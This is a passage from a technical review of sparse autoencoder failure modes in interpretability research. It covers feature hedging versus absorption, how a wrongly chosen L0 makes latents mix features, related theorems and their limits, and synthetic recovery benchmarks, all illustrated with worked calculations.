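| Positive correlation | 20% | 10% | The same kind of mixture at a low L1 penalty, feature 1 only at a high one |
| Negative correlation | 10% | 20% | Feature 1 minus some of feature 2 |

In the independent case, the latent was clean, but the decoder bias had learned feature 2 at a strength of 0.2, the feature's average strength. The decoder bias is a fixed offset that the SAE adds to every reconstruction. Without the offset, the squared error is 1 on the 20 per cent of inputs that contain feature 2, or 0.20 on average. With an offset of 0.2, the error is 0.64 on those inputs and 0.04 on the others, or 0.16 on average.

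The parent-and-child test used the same frequencies as the dog-and-animal example. The single latent contained about a quarter as much of the child as of the parent, in both its encoder and its decoder. Raising the L1 penalty did not prevent this mixing. Because the child never occurs without the parent, a positive encoder weight on the child doesn't make the latent fire on any additional inputs.

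When the features were merely correlated, the latent mixed the features at a penalty coefficient of 0.001 but represented only one at 0.1. Chanin and colleagues explain that a positive weight on feature 2 now makes the latent fire when feature 2 occurs alone, which the penalty discourages. They add that this works only if the correlation is weak enough, and in this experiment it was about 0.13.

When two features were negatively correlated, the latent for one also included a negative component of the other. No increase in the sparsity penalty removed this component, because a negative encoder weight never makes a latent fire more often. An SAE for a language model might therefore have a latent for recipes that also subtracts a little of "football" from the reconstruction, because recipes rarely mention football.

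With two latents, the SAE recovered both features perfectly whether their correlation was positive or negative, even at the low penalty that had produced a mixture before. So correlation causes hedging only when there are too few latents. But when the features are a parent and child, adding a second latent replaces hedging with absorption.

### Why squared error favours a mixture

The parent-and-child case is simple enough to solve exactly. Take a tied SAE with one latent and no biases, and ignore the sparsity penalty. If the latent's direction is w, with length one, it fires at w·x and reconstructs the activation x as (w·x)w. The squared error is then ‖x‖² − (w·x)², by Pythagoras, and its average is

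E‖x‖² − wᵀMw, where M = E[xxᵀ].

M is the second-moment matrix of the data. The first term does not depend on w, so the best direction maximizes wᵀMw. That direction is the leading eigenvector of M, and the maximum is its eigenvalue.

Suppose the parent occurs alone with probability 0.3 and with the child with probability 0.1. If the axes are the two feature directions, the diagonal entries of M are 0.4 for the parent and 0.1 for the child, and the off-diagonal entries are 0.1. Write the eigenvector as d₁ + rd₂, where r is the amount of child per unit of parent, and call the eigenvalue m. Then

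0.4 + 0.1r = m and 0.1 + 0.1r = mr.

Eliminating m gives r² + 3r − 1 = 0, so r is about 0.30 and m is about 0.43. The average of ‖x‖² is 0.3 × 1 + 0.1 × 2 = 0.5, which leaves an error of about 0.5 − 0.43 = 0.07. A clean parent latent has wᵀMw = 0.4, so its error is 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.10.

| Features present | Share of inputs | Error of clean latent | Error of best latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parent only | 30% | 0 | 0.08 |
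| Parent and child | 10% | 1 | 0.45 |
| Average over all inputs | | 0.10 | 0.07 |

The mixture produces a small error on the common inputs, but it more than halves the large error on the rarer ones. This lowers the loss because squaring gives large errors disproportionate weight.

For other frequencies, let p be the probability that the parent occurs alone and q the probability that both occur. The same steps give

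qr² + pr − q = 0.

The clean solution, r = 0, satisfies this equation only if q = 0, meaning the child never occurs. An equivalent equation appears in an earlier post, also called *Feature Hedging* (2025). For the frequencies in the single-latent experiment, 0.20 and 0.05, r is 0.24, close to the quarter that the trained SAE learned. If the parent usually occurs with the child (p = 0.1 and q = 0.3), r rises to 0.85 and the latent points almost midway between the two features. Chanin and colleagues plotted the loss for p = 0.3 and q = 0.1, and again with the values swapped. In both cases the minimum was at a mixture, and adding an L1 penalty of 0.1 did not move it.

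Without a bias, even independent features would mix, because M contains the average product of their strengths, which is positive whenever they sometimes occur together. For the independent features in the first test, the best direction would contain 0.62 of feature 2 per unit of feature 1. A decoder bias can account for the features' averages, and whether they mix then depends on their covariance. The covariance is zero for independent features and negative for negatively correlated ones, which explains why the first test gave a clean latent and the last test gave a negative mixture.

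The severity of the problem depends heavily on how the parent's occurrences are divided among its children. *Broken Latents* suggests that it may be less severe if the parent occurs without any given child much more often than with it. The eigenvector supports this. If a parent always occurs with exactly one of 100 equally common children, the best latent contains about 0.01 of each child, and its cosine similarity with the parent is about 0.995.

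The direction of a hedged latent depends on how often the features occur together in the training data. An SAE trained on more texts about dogs would learn an "animal" latent that leans further towards dogs, even though the network's own "animal" direction had not changed. One could still argue that a hedged latent is not wrong, since it is the best summary of the data that a single direction can give.

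### A different measure of error

The earlier *Feature Hedging* post also tested a loss that averages the length of the error without squaring it. With p = 0.35 and q = 0.2, the clean parent latent has the lowest loss. It misses the child by 1 on 20 per cent of inputs, for an average of 0.20. A latent midway between the features reconstructs the input perfectly when both are present but misses by 0.71 when the parent is alone, which happens on 35 per cent of inputs, for an average of 0.25. No direction between these two has a lower loss than both, so mixing in a little of the child does not help. By the same arithmetic, the clean latent has the lowest loss as long as the child accompanies the parent less than about 41 per cent of the time.

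However, this loss can have several local minima, and training may end at the wrong one. The post therefore proposed "snap loss", which starts with squared error to bring the latents close to the true features, then switches to the unsquared error. This gave clean latents in all the single-latent tests and returned the decoder bias to zero.

A larger test had 20 features with random correlations and an SAE with five latents. Five of the features were uncorrelated with one another and present on about 25 per cent of inputs, and the other 15 were present on about 10 per cent. An ordinary SAE mainly learned the five common features but mixed in parts of all the others. Snap loss gave much cleaner latents, but it no longer prevented hedging when the rarer features were present on 15 per cent of inputs. It also failed when a parent feature never occurred without at least one of its 14 children.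 Both conditions seem likely in language, which limits how useful the method could be.

### Five latents and twenty features

With more than one latent, a narrow SAE also has to select which features to represent. *Broken Latents* tested this with 20 perpendicular features in 50 dimensions and an SAE with five latents. From feature 0 to feature 19, the probability rose to 0.3 while the strength fell from 20 to 1. Leaving out a feature adds its squared strength to the error whenever it occurs, so the most valuable features should be those with the highest

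probability × strength².

The five features worth giving a latent were features 4 to 8. The most common feature was too weak to be worth one, and the strongest was too rare. When the features were independent, both a tied and an untied SAE learned exactly these five.

In the next version, feature 12 was the parent of features 5 and 7, so it was present whenever either of them was. Feature 12 had no latent of its own. A tied SAE, which had prevented absorption when there were enough latents, now added some of feature 12 to the latents for features 5 and 7. Each of these latents also contained a negative amount of the other's feature. According to the post, this is probably because both latents add feature 12 when features 5 and 7 occur together, and the negative parts offset the excess.

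The five latents were still perpendicular to one another. Two latents that each contain an amount a of feature 12 and an amount −b of the other latent's feature are perpendicular when 2b = a². So a penalty on the cosine similarity between latents, like those Anders and colleagues had tried, would have no effect on them.

The mixing was visible in how strongly the latents fired. The latent for feature 7 fired strongly when feature 7 was present and weakly when only feature 12 was. Each of these levels split in two, depending on whether feature 5 was also present, so a histogram of the latent's activations had four peaks, compared with one for a clean latent. *Broken Latents* therefore added a loss term that pushed each latent to be perpendicular to any input on which it fired at less than 70 per cent of its recent maximum. With this term, the SAE again recovered features 4 to 8.

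The extra loss term worked less well when the parent was feature 6, the most valuable feature. An ordinary tied SAE used two latents for mixtures of features 5, 6 and 7 and used the spare one for feature 3. With the extra loss term, all five latents were clean, but none represented feature 6. The post suggests that the term made it hard for the latent on feature 3 to move to feature 6. Reducing the space to 19 dimensions, so that the features overlapped slightly, gave similar but noisier results. The method has not worked well on language models, possibly because the peaks overlap there.

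Narrow SAEs mix features even when the experimenter chooses a suitable L0. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Sparse but Wrong*, trained BatchTopK SAEs with 25 latents on 50 randomly correlated features. On average, each input activated 7.6 of the 25 most frequent features, which a narrow SAE should learn ahead of the others. The latents were cleanest when L0 was near 7.6, but even then they contained parts of the less frequent features. According to *L0 is not a neutral hyperparameter*, an SAE can reduce its error by mixing correlated features both when it has too few latents and when too few latents fire on each input.

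The *SynthSAEBench* data have 16,384 features, four times the number of latents in the SAEs. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that stronger correlations between these features improved reconstruction but slightly lowered F1. Hedging would have both effects, because a mixed latent reconstructs more of a correlated input but tracks its own feature less exactly.

### How hedging differs from absorption

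The same parent and child features can produce either hedging or absorption. In the dog-and-animal data, hedging occurs with one latent and absorption with two.

| | Hedging | Absorption |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | Squared reconstruction error | Pressure for a sparse code |
| Features with their own latents | Only one of the two | Both |
| Relation between the features | Any correlation | Parent and child |
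| In a wider SAE | Less severe | More severe |
| Encoder and decoder | Mix in nearly the same way | Mix in different ways |

Hedging and absorption also have different consequences for someone reading the latents. In the dog-and-animal data, the equation above gives a hedged animal latent that fires at 0.97 on other animals and at 1.20 on dogs, so it detects every animal but fires too strongly on dogs. The absorbed latent fires at 1 on other animals and not at all on dogs. Hedging does less harm to detection here, though with a merely correlated feature a hedged latent can also fire when its main feature is absent.

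Hedging affects the encoder and decoder similarly because this reduces the reconstruction error. A hedged latent must add some of the second feature to the output. The error is lowest if it adds more when that feature is present, which requires a similar weight in the encoder. Absorption requires the encoder and decoder to differ, so tying their weights can prevent absorption but not hedging.

Hedging and absorption also respond differently when an SAE gains a latent. If a hedged animal latent is joined by a new latent for dogs, the dog component should disappear from the animal latent's decoder. If absorption follows, it changes the animal latent's encoder but not its decoder. Chanin and colleagues therefore used changes in the decoder to look for hedging in language models.

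### The trade-off in Matryoshka SAEs

Widening an SAE reduces hedging but makes absorption more likely. Matryoshka SAEs, which are designed to prevent absorption, are prone to hedging because their first few latents must reconstruct the input on their own, as a narrow SAE would.

*Broken Latents* tested the design's assumption that a very narrow SAE would learn the parent feature alone. The data had a parent present on 30 per cent of inputs, two children each present on 40 per cent of those inputs, and a fourth, independent feature. Tied and untied SAEs with one latent learned nearly the same mixture of the parent and both children, with none of the independent feature. For these frequencies, the eigenvector calculation gives about half a unit of each child per unit of parent.

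The earlier *Feature Hedging* post found the same problem in a complete Matryoshka SAE. The data had three parent features with three mutually exclusive children each, plus eight independent features, and the SAE's levels contained 3, 12 and 20 latents. The first three latents tracked the parents but included parts of their children. This mixing can spread to the children's latents, because if a parent's latent always adds a little of each child, the latent for one child must subtract the other two to correct the reconstruction. Snap loss removed nearly all the mixing in this test.

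Chanin and colleagues instead gave each level's loss its own weight β. For a parent's latent, hedging makes the encoder weight on a child positive, while absorption makes it negative, so the right values of β could make the two effects cancel. Their test had one parent feature, present on 25 per cent of inputs, and three child features, each present on 15 per cent of the inputs containing the parent. The SAE had four latents and one inner level containing only the first latent. They started it at the correct solution to see which way training would move it.

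With β = 0 for the inner level, the model was an ordinary SAE and absorbed the parent feature. When the first latent learned only from the inner level, which is equivalent to an infinite β, it hedged. At β = 0.25 the two effects roughly cancelled and the latents were nearly perfect. The balance depends on the data, so a β that suits one set of feature frequencies may not suit another.

A single β may not suit every child of the same parent. When Chanin and colleagues changed the children's probabilities to 2, 20 and 50 per cent, the best compromise was about β = 0.17. The parent's latent then slightly hedged the most common child, while the rarest child slightly absorbed the parent. A rough calculation suggests why. Making a small hole for a child saves some L1 and adds some error at the inner level, both in proportion to how often the child occurs. The frequency therefore cancels, and the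 pull towards absorption is about equally strong for every child. The pull towards hedging is stronger for children that accompany the parent more often, so no single β can balance the two pulls for all three children. Chanin and colleagues suggest learning a separate weight for each latent, but leave this to future work.

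## What happens when too few or too many latents may fire?

An SAE can have a latent for every feature and still mix features if the wrong number of latents fire on each input. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso argued in *Sparse but Wrong* that an SAE learns the wrong directions when this number, called the L0, is wrong, so researchers can't freely choose it to trade a shorter description of each input for a more accurate one, as they usually do.

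### Five features

The smallest test had five perpendicular features in 20 dimensions. Each was present on 40 per cent of inputs, so the true L0 was 2. Feature 0 had a correlation of 0.4 with each of the other four, which were uncorrelated with one another. A BatchTopK SAE with five latents and an L0 of 2 recovered all five features.

They then lowered the L0 to 1.8. BatchTopK allows a fractional L0 because it fixes only the average number of active latents over a batch. This SAE started at the correct solution, so any mixing had to come from training. The latents for features 1 to 4 each gained a positive amount of feature 0, but none of one another's features. When the correlation was −0.4, the same latents gained a negative amount of feature 0.

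Across correlations from −0.5 to 0.5, stronger correlations caused more mixing, and the mixing always had the same sign as the correlation. Uncorrelated features did not mix. The mixing also grew as the L0 fell from 2.0 to 1.7, and below 1.7 the latents hardly resembled the features. The SAE was more fragile when the feature directions overlapped. In that case, an L0 of 1.8 damaged the latents too much to study the mixing, but at 1.9 the pattern was the same, with more noise.

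### Fifty features

The larger test had 50 perpendicular features in 100 dimensions, with random positive and negative correlations. Their strengths varied around 1 with a standard deviation of 0.15, and their firing probabilities fell linearly from 0.345 to 0.05. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso give the true L0 as 11, but the probabilities add up to 9.9, so at least one of the figures is approximate. They trained SAEs with 50 latents at three values of L0.

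| L0 | What the SAE learned |
|---|---|
| 5 | Every latent mixed features, and those for common features were the worst |
| 11 | All 50 features |
| 18 | Many correct latents, with mixtures among the rest |

*L0 is not a neutral hyperparameter* describes a similar test with 20 features, of which about five were present at a time. Feature 0 was positively correlated with all the others. At an L0 of 4, the SAE had no separate latent for feature 0, and every other latent included some of it. At an L0 of 3, the latents for the ten or so most common other features no longer resembled those features. An L0 of 6 caused only slight errors, but at 8 most latents were wrong. In another run, the L0 fell slowly from 10 to 2 during training. The latents for rare features were the worst while the L0 was above 5, and those for common features went wrong once it dropped below 5.

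Setting L0 too high is therefore not reliably safer than setting it too low. L0 values of 18 and 8 were each about 1.6 times the true L0 in their respective experiments, but many latents were correct at 18 and most were wrong at 8.

### Why the wrong dictionary has a lower error

For the 50-feature data, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also built an SAE by hand from the true directions and limited it to an L0 of 5. Its mean squared error was 4.88, compared with 2.73 for the trained SAE. The correct dictionary has a higher error because it must leave out about six of the 11 active features on each input. BatchTopK drops the weakest firings, whose squared strength averages about 0.8 each, so the expected error is about 4.8. A mixed latent reduces the error by restoring part of a feature whose own latent cannot fire.

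The comparison slightly favours the trained SAE because it can learn a decoder bias, while the hand-built one had none. By a rough calculation, the best bias would lower the correct dictionary's error from 4.88 to about 4.1, which would still leave most of the gap.

A smaller case shows the incentive exactly. Take two perpendicular features of strength 1 and a tied SAE with two latents and no biases, only one of which may fire on each input. Each feature occurs alone with probability 0.3, and the two occur together with probability 0.1. Now tilt each latent by an angle θ towards the other feature. When a feature occurs alone, its latent misses it slightly, with a squared error of sin²θ. When both occur, one latent fires and the error is 1 − sin 2θ. The average error is

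0.6 sin²θ + 0.1(1 − sin 2θ),

which is lowest when tan 2θ = 1/3, or θ ≈ 9.2 degrees.

| Features present | Share of inputs | Error of correct latents | Error with a 9.2-degree tilt |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 60% | 0 | 0.026 |
| Both | 10% | 1 | 0.684 |
| Neither | 30% | 0 | 0 |
| Average | | 0.100 | 0.084 |

The error falls further, to 0.070, if the latent for feature 2 stays clean and only the other tilts, by about 17 degrees. The tilted latent then fires only on inputs with feature 1 alone, which have probability 0.3, and on inputs with both features, which have probability 0.1. These are the frequencies of the parent and child in the hedging calculation, so the best mixture is the same, with 0.30 of feature 2 per unit of feature 1. A limit on firing has the same effect here as a missing latent, because the latent for feature 2 doesn't fire on inputs with both features.

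### Two theorems

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso prove two results about this incentive. Both assume perpendicular features and a tied SAE with one latent per feature and no biases.

According to the first theorem, which covers two features when only one latent may fire, the SAE with the lowest expected error mixes the features if they ever occur together. The correct dictionary is therefore not the global minimum. The proof relies on numerical examples. In one, feature 1 occurs alone on 40 per cent of inputs and with feature 2 on another 40 per cent. Feature 2 never occurs alone. The correct latents have an error of 0.4, and replacing the first with a mixture of features 1 and 2 in the ratio 0.6 to 0.4 reduces the error to about 0.154.

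The second theorem covers any number of features and a TopK SAE with any k. It requires a nonzero probability that latent i fires while feature j is present but feature j's latent does not fire. It also assumes that strengths vary continuously, so ties for last place have probability zero. Under these conditions, the correct dictionary is not even a local minimum.

The proof tilts a single latent, replacing dᵢ with dᵢ + εdⱼ and rescaling it to length one. Let mᵢ and mⱼ be the strengths of the two features. On the inputs where feature j's latent is left out, the error from these two features becomes

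(mⱼ − εmᵢ)² / (1 + ε²).

For small ε, the tilt lowers the error on the first kind of input by about 2εmᵢmⱼ. On all other inputs, the error rises only in proportion to ε². If both strengths are 1 and ε is 0.1, the error on the first kind of input falls from 1 to 0.80. The error rises from 0 to 0.01 when feature i occurs without feature j, and from 0 to 0.02 when both are present and both latents fire. However rare the first kind of input is, a small enough tilt lowers the average error. This agrees with the five-feature test, where training moved away from the correct solution.

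The theorem applies whenever some input contains more than k features, which can happen even when k equals the true L0, the average number of features per input. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso describe it more narrowly, as applying when k is below the true L0. With five independent features that are each present on 40 per cent of inputs, the true L0 is 2, but 32 per cent of inputs contain three or more features. Training would therefore favour mixing features in a TopK SAE like the theorem's, even at k = 2. BatchTopK largely avoids this because it can use fewer latents on inputs with few features and more on inputs with many. This probably helped the trained SAEs recover all the features at the true L0.

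### Why the sign follows the correlation

The theorems and the two-feature example do not fully explain how the trained SAEs mixed features. In the example, each feature is present on 40 per cent of inputs, and both are present on 10 per cent. Independent features would occur together on 16 per cent, so these two are negatively correlated, yet the best latents contain positive mixtures of them. Mixing in the example depends on whether the features occur together at all, whereas in the trained SAEs it followed their correlation.

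In the second theorem, the tilt is always towards adding feature j, because strengths are positive and the gain 2εmᵢmⱼ is therefore positive only when ε is. The formula does not support the remark after the theorem, which suggests that negative correlation reverses the tilt.

The more likely explanation is the decoder bias, which the theorems leave out. Suppose that the firings of features 0 and 1 have a correlation of 0.4, and that a low L0 makes the SAE drop some of feature 0's firings at random. Feature 0 is present on 64 per cent of inputs with feature 1 and on 24 per cent of those without it. The bias can make up for the average loss by adding a fixed amount of feature 0 to every input. That amount is too small when feature 1 is present, so latent 1 can reduce the error by adding more. With a correlation of −0.4, the percentages are 16 and 56, and the fixed amount is too large when feature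 1 is present, so latent 1 can reduce the error by subtracting some. With no correlation, the fixed amount is right on average whether or not feature 1 is present, so latent 1 can represent feature 1 alone. The bias had the same role in the single-latent hedging tests.

### Why too many firings also cause mixing

When the L0 is too low, a wrong dictionary has a lower training loss than the correct one. When it is too high, many wrong dictionaries may have the same loss as the correct one.

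For example, suppose that both latents may fire on the two features above, and that the SAE has separate encoder and decoder weights. One latent has the decoder direction d₁ − 0.3d₂ and the other has d₂. (The first has length slightly greater than one, but rescaling it changes nothing important.) When feature 1 occurs alone, the first latent fires at 1 and the second at 0.3, and their sum is exactly d₁. When both features occur, the latents fire at 1 and 1.3. Reconstruction is perfect on every input, even though the first latent subtracts some of feature 2's direction.

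This solution uses 1.1 latents per input on average, while the correct one uses 0.8. Both have zero reconstruction error. An L0 of 0.8 would rule out this solution, but an L0 of 1.1 allows both. The direction of the error is also arbitrary, since −0.3 could have been −0.2. This fits the 20-feature test, where the mixtures at high L0 showed no systematic pattern.

*L0 is not a neutral hyperparameter* used this difference to repair the SAE. It trained one SAE on the reconstruction error at L0 = 4 plus λ times the error at L0 = 8. With λ = 1, feature 0 had its own latent, but the other latents still contained some of it. With λ = 20, the SAE recovered all 20 features. The heavily weighted error at L0 = 8 penalizes the low-L0 mixtures, and the error at L0 = 4 helps distinguish among the remaining solutions. In the two-feature example, if only the stronger latent may fire, the average error is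 0.100 for the correct dictionary and about 0.136 for the wrong one. The method still requires one L0 below the true value, one above it, and a suitable λ.

SAEs with an L1 penalty can end up with far too many active latents even when no one has chosen a high L0. In one set of runs in *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, each input had about six features present. With a penalty of 0.0003, about 75 latents fired and the median feature's best cosine was 0.51. With a penalty of 0.003, about 115 fired, but the cosine was higher, at 0.73. So when the L0 is this far above the true value, getting closer to it does not necessarily improve the directions.

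### Plots of sparsity against reconstruction

Most papers that propose a new SAE design plot reconstruction error against L0 and treat the design with the lowest curve as the best. *AdaptiveK* (2025), for example, presents better reconstruction at equal sparsity as evidence that its design is better than earlier ones. *The sparsity vs reconstruction tradeoff illusion* challenges the underlying assumptions that better reconstruction at the same L0 means a better SAE and that all reasonably low L0 values are equally valid.

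The 50-feature data contradict both. At every L0 below 11, the trained SAEs had a lower error than the correct dictionary. Even at an L0 of 1, where their latents had almost no relation to the true features, they would look better on the plot. A training method that always found the true features would therefore look worse. At the true L0, the trained SAE and the correct dictionary were the same. Above it, the plot may not separate right dictionaries from wrong ones, since both can have an error near zero.

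At an L0 of 5, the hand-built SAE has the right directions but misses more than half of the features present, so one could question whether it is correct. Its latents are still easier to interpret than ones that mix many features, which matters because researchers use SAEs to find out what a network represents. The mixtures are better for someone who only wants to compress activations into five numbers.

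Trained SAEs can show the same reversal. In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that matching-pursuit SAEs, which choose their latents one at a time, had the best reconstruction but poor MCC and F1 scores. Matryoshka SAEs had the best MCC and F1 scores despite poor reconstruction.

### Starting too low or too high

If the true L0 is unknown, one option is to guess it and correct the guess during training. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tried this on the 50-feature data with one SAE that started at an L0 of 20 and another that started at 2. Both moved steadily to 11 over 25,000 training steps and stayed there for another 5,000. The SAE that started too high learned the correct features, but the one that started too low still had many wrong latents at the end.

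Their explanation is that training at a low L0 actively shapes the latents into mixtures that work well together, and these can remain a local minimum after the limit rises. At a high L0, no particular mixture has an advantage, so the latents are freer to move once the limit falls and the correct dictionary becomes the better solution. The test does not prove that the damage is permanent, because the SAE had only 5,000 steps at the correct L0 and might have recovered with more. But it gives a practical reason to start with too high an L0 and lower it when the correct value is unknown.

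### Finding the true L0 without the features

To locate the true L0 without knowing the features, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso proposed measuring how similar the latents are to one another. Their measure, decoder pairwise cosine similarity, is the average absolute cosine over all pairs of decoder directions. For h latents with directions wᵢ, it is

c_dec = 2/(h(h − 1)) · Σᵢ<ⱼ |cos(wᵢ, wⱼ)|.

If many latents contain some of the same feature, they should point in more similar directions. Suppose the true features are perpendicular, and two latents of length one contain amounts γ₁ and γ₂ of a shared feature but otherwise each contain only their own feature. Their cosine is then γ₁γ₂. If both amounts are 0.3, the cosine is 0.09, compared with zero for clean latents. The sign of the mixing doesn't change the cosine's absolute value. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso prove that mixing a shared feature into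 at least two latents in this way always raises the average absolute cosine.

In the 50-feature data, with five training runs for each L0, the measure was lowest at the true L0 of 11. The minimum was still near the true L0 when the features were squeezed into 40 dimensions, so that their directions had to overlap. For SAEs with only 25 latents, the measure was lowest near an L0 of 7.6, where the latents were cleanest but still mixed features. The lowest value therefore indicates the best available L0, but the latents at that L0 may not be clean.

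The measure misses some kinds of mixing. It would be as low for the diagonal latents in the shapes-and-colours experiment, or for the perpendicular mixtures in *Broken Latents*, as for correct latents. It works in the L0 tests because a wrong L0 in those tests spreads the same features over many latents.

Using the measure requires training a series of SAEs at different values of L0. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also tried adjusting L0 automatically during a single run, starting too high and moving it in whichever direction lowered c_dec. This worked very well on toy data but needed a lot of tuning on language models, partly because c_dec responds slowly to changes in L0. *SoftSAE* (2026) instead learns how many latents to use for each input.

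### JumpReLU SAEs

In JumpReLU SAEs, the experimenter controls L0 indirectly, by choosing the weight of a penalty on firing. On the 50-feature data, c_dec was again lowest at an L0 of 11. The L0 also stayed close to 11 over a wide range of penalty weights, so an experimenter could find this L0 without choosing the weight precisely.

The way each kind of mistake changes the loss may explain why. Silencing a latent whose feature is present with strength 1 adds about 1 to the squared error and removes one unit of penalty. Firing a latent for an absent feature adds both error and penalty. If the latents are correct, the loss is therefore lowest when they fire for exactly the features that are present, as long as the penalty weight is above zero but well below 1. A similar tolerance may lie behind the broad range of good L1 penalties that Conjecture found in 2022. But this tolerance depends on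 a clear gap between present and absent features, and the strengths in the 50-feature data were nearly all between 0.5 and 1.5. If many features fired weakly, a larger weight would silence some of them, and the L0 would probably fall more gradually.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso limit their claims to features that are fixed directions. They did not study correlations in which one feature depends on another more than the reverse. They expect their BatchTopK results to apply to TopK SAEs but did not test them separately. In language models, the curve of c_dec can be nearly flat over a wide range of L0. They therefore recommend c_dec mainly for ruling out clearly wrong L0 values, especially ones that are too low, and advise combining it with other tests where available.

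## Is the loss, the training or the encoder at fault?

An SAE can end up with a mixed latent for three reasons:

- The loss may be lower for a wrong dictionary than for the true one, as with absorption or an L0 that is too low.
- The loss may favour the true dictionary, but training may stop at a worse one.
- The dictionary may be right, but the encoder may be unable to compute the right code from it.

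An experimenter who knows the true features can test whether the loss, the training or the encoder is at fault. If the trained SAE has a lower loss than an SAE built from the true directions, the loss is at fault. If it has a higher loss, training is at fault. To test the encoder, the experimenter can keep the dictionary and compute each code by another method.

### Full recovery when features are extremely rare

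*On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) studies when low reconstruction error is enough to recover the features. Its SAE has tied weights, no biases and no sparsity penalty. The features are independent, and each is absent with probability S. The paper's definition of "full recovery" is stricter than finding the right directions, because the latent activations must equal the feature strengths on every input, apart from the order of the latents and any surplus latents that stay at zero.

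Their main positive result assumes that no two feature directions have a positive inner product. Under this assumption, the true directions minimise the loss and give full recovery as S approaches 1, because almost every input with any features has just one. If only feature 1 is present, its latent fires at the right strength, and every other latent receives zero or a negative number, which the ReLU sets to zero.

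At ordinary levels of sparsity, features also occur together, and the negative inner products between their directions then reduce their activations. In one example from Cui and colleagues, three features lie in a plane, arranged like the three colours described earlier, with strengths 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3. When the latents use the true directions, they fire at 0.3, 0 and 0.

This example combines two problems. Equal amounts of the three features cancel, so strengths of 0.4, 0.2 and 0 would produce the same activation. No method could tell these inputs apart, so this ambiguity does not come from the SAE. The rest of the error comes from the encoder. Even if the strengths really were 0.4, 0.2 and 0, the SAE would still give 0.3, 0 and 0, although the right code is recoverable because only one mixture of at most two features fits this activation.

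The reconstruction loss can also be zero when the code is wrong. Let D be the true dictionary and e the difference between the true strengths and the latent activations. An SAE with the true dictionary has a reconstruction error of ‖De‖² and a code error of ‖e‖². In another of Cui and colleagues' examples, two antipodal features have strengths 1.0 and 0.8. They sum to 0.2 of the first direction, so the latents fire at 0.2 and 0. Each is 0.8 too low, so the code error is 1.28, but the reconstruction is perfect because equal amounts of opposite directions cancel.

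As a remedy, Cui and colleagues propose weighting the reconstruction error by coordinate, with smaller weights for activation coordinates that mix more features. They use a coordinate's variance as a rough measure of how monosemantic it is. In a test with 200 features in 20 dimensions, the reweighted SAE had a lower code error than an ordinary one when features were common, and about the same reconstruction error. But reweighting cannot fix the antipodal example, because it only multiplies an error that is already zero. The meaning of the weights is also unclear in a residual stream, where no coordinate is special.

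The theorems' positive result covers at most two features per dimension, because a space of d dimensions has room for at most 2d directions with no positive inner products between any pair. The synthetic test had ten features per dimension, so the theorem does not explain why each latent in that test responded to fewer features as the features became rarer.

Cui and colleagues also state that the true dictionary is the only optimum as S approaches 1, provided there are exactly as many latents as features. The shapes-and-colours arrangement is a counterexample. None of its inner products is positive, but a cross of four latents reconstructs the data perfectly at any angle, even if every input contains a single feature. (The published proof works through only the case of two perpendicular features in two dimensions.)

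A sparsity penalty would break this tie, because the true axes give a lower L1 norm when features occur alone. Recovering the features therefore requires a training method that rewards a sparse code, in addition to features that are rare.

A similar problem affects the claim that SAEs fail at ordinary sparsity. Cui and colleagues derive it by arguing that the true directions minimise the reconstruction error at that sparsity too, at least when the features form antipodal pairs or regular polygons. But if an SAE has a fourth latent for the three features in a plane, it can arrange its four latents in a cross and reconstruct everything perfectly. The true directions reconstruct only half of the activation when two of the features are present at strength 1. So this SAE fails because a wrong dictionary has a lower loss than the true one.

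### Where training can get stuck

In the shapes-and-colours experiment, many SAEs also missed the true axes when most inputs contained a single feature. The loss cannot explain this failure, because the true axes had the lower L1 in that case.

Tang, Saini and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability*, offer a general account of such failures. They assume that features almost always occur alone, which simplifies the loss to a sum of one error per feature. They prove that, for n features, this changes the loss by at most n²C(1 − S)², where C is the largest possible reconstruction error and S is the probability that a given feature is absent. If one feature is present on average, the bound equals C, so it is useful only when features are much rarer than that.

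The simplest example from Tang and colleagues has two perpendicular, equally important features and two latents. The first latent has encoder direction d₁ + d₂ and decoder direction (d₁ + d₂)/2, and the second is dead. Whichever feature is present, the SAE reconstructs half of each, with a squared error of one half. Changing only the encoder does not reduce this error as long as the same latents fire, and neither does changing only the decoder. They call such a point a partial minimum. They state that one exists for every way of dividing the features into groups, with one latent per group, as long as an encoder can produce that division and at least one group has several features. In their view, gradient descent can get stuck at these points.

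A short calculation shows that the trap is weaker than it looks. Suppose the only live latent has a direction of length one, with components v₁ and v₂ along the two features. Let M₁ and M₂ be the features' importances, meaning how often each occurs multiplied by its average squared strength. With the best encoder for that direction, the error is

M₁(1 − v₁²) + M₂(1 − v₂²).

If the importances are equal, the error is the same for every direction, so a mixed latent does as well as a clean one. If feature 1 is more important, the error falls steadily as the latent turns towards it, so there is no longer a partial minimum at a mixed latent. The theorem therefore cannot hold as generally as Tang and colleagues state it. An L1 penalty also favours the clean latent when the importances are equal. A latent midway between two features of strength 1 has activation 0.71 on both kinds of input, while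 a clean one has activation 1 on one kind and 0 on the other.

When the features are perpendicular, the lasting damage comes from the dead latent, which leaves one feature unrepresented. If the features' directions overlap, the best direction for a single latent lies between them, and the mixture can persist until another latent becomes available. A common fix is to restart dead latents in directions that the SAE reconstructs poorly. Tang and colleagues found that this lowered the final loss of an SAE on the language model Llama 3.1 8B, but a lower loss does not necessarily mean that the latents were cleaner.

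Tang and colleagues also explain absorption as a partial minimum. But their simplified loss treats each feature separately, which doesn't fit a strict hierarchy, where a child feature never occurs without its parent. The earlier proof that absorption lowers the loss explains absorption more directly, and it implies that the loss is at fault.

### The synthetic benchmark

Tang and colleagues tested SAEs with 16,000 latents on 1,000 features in 768 dimensions, with about ten features present on each input. They counted a feature as recovered if its best match among the encoder directions scored above 0.95. They also tried to help the SAEs with "feature anchoring", a penalty that pulls some latents towards feature directions the experimenter already knows. They anchored 100 features and measured recovery only on the others.

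| SAE design | Recovered | Recovered with anchoring |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 84.9% | 87.6% |
| BatchTopK | 84.8% | 89.4% |
| Matryoshka | 83.7% | 87.3% |
| ReLU | 0% | 0% |
| JumpReLU | 0% | 0% |

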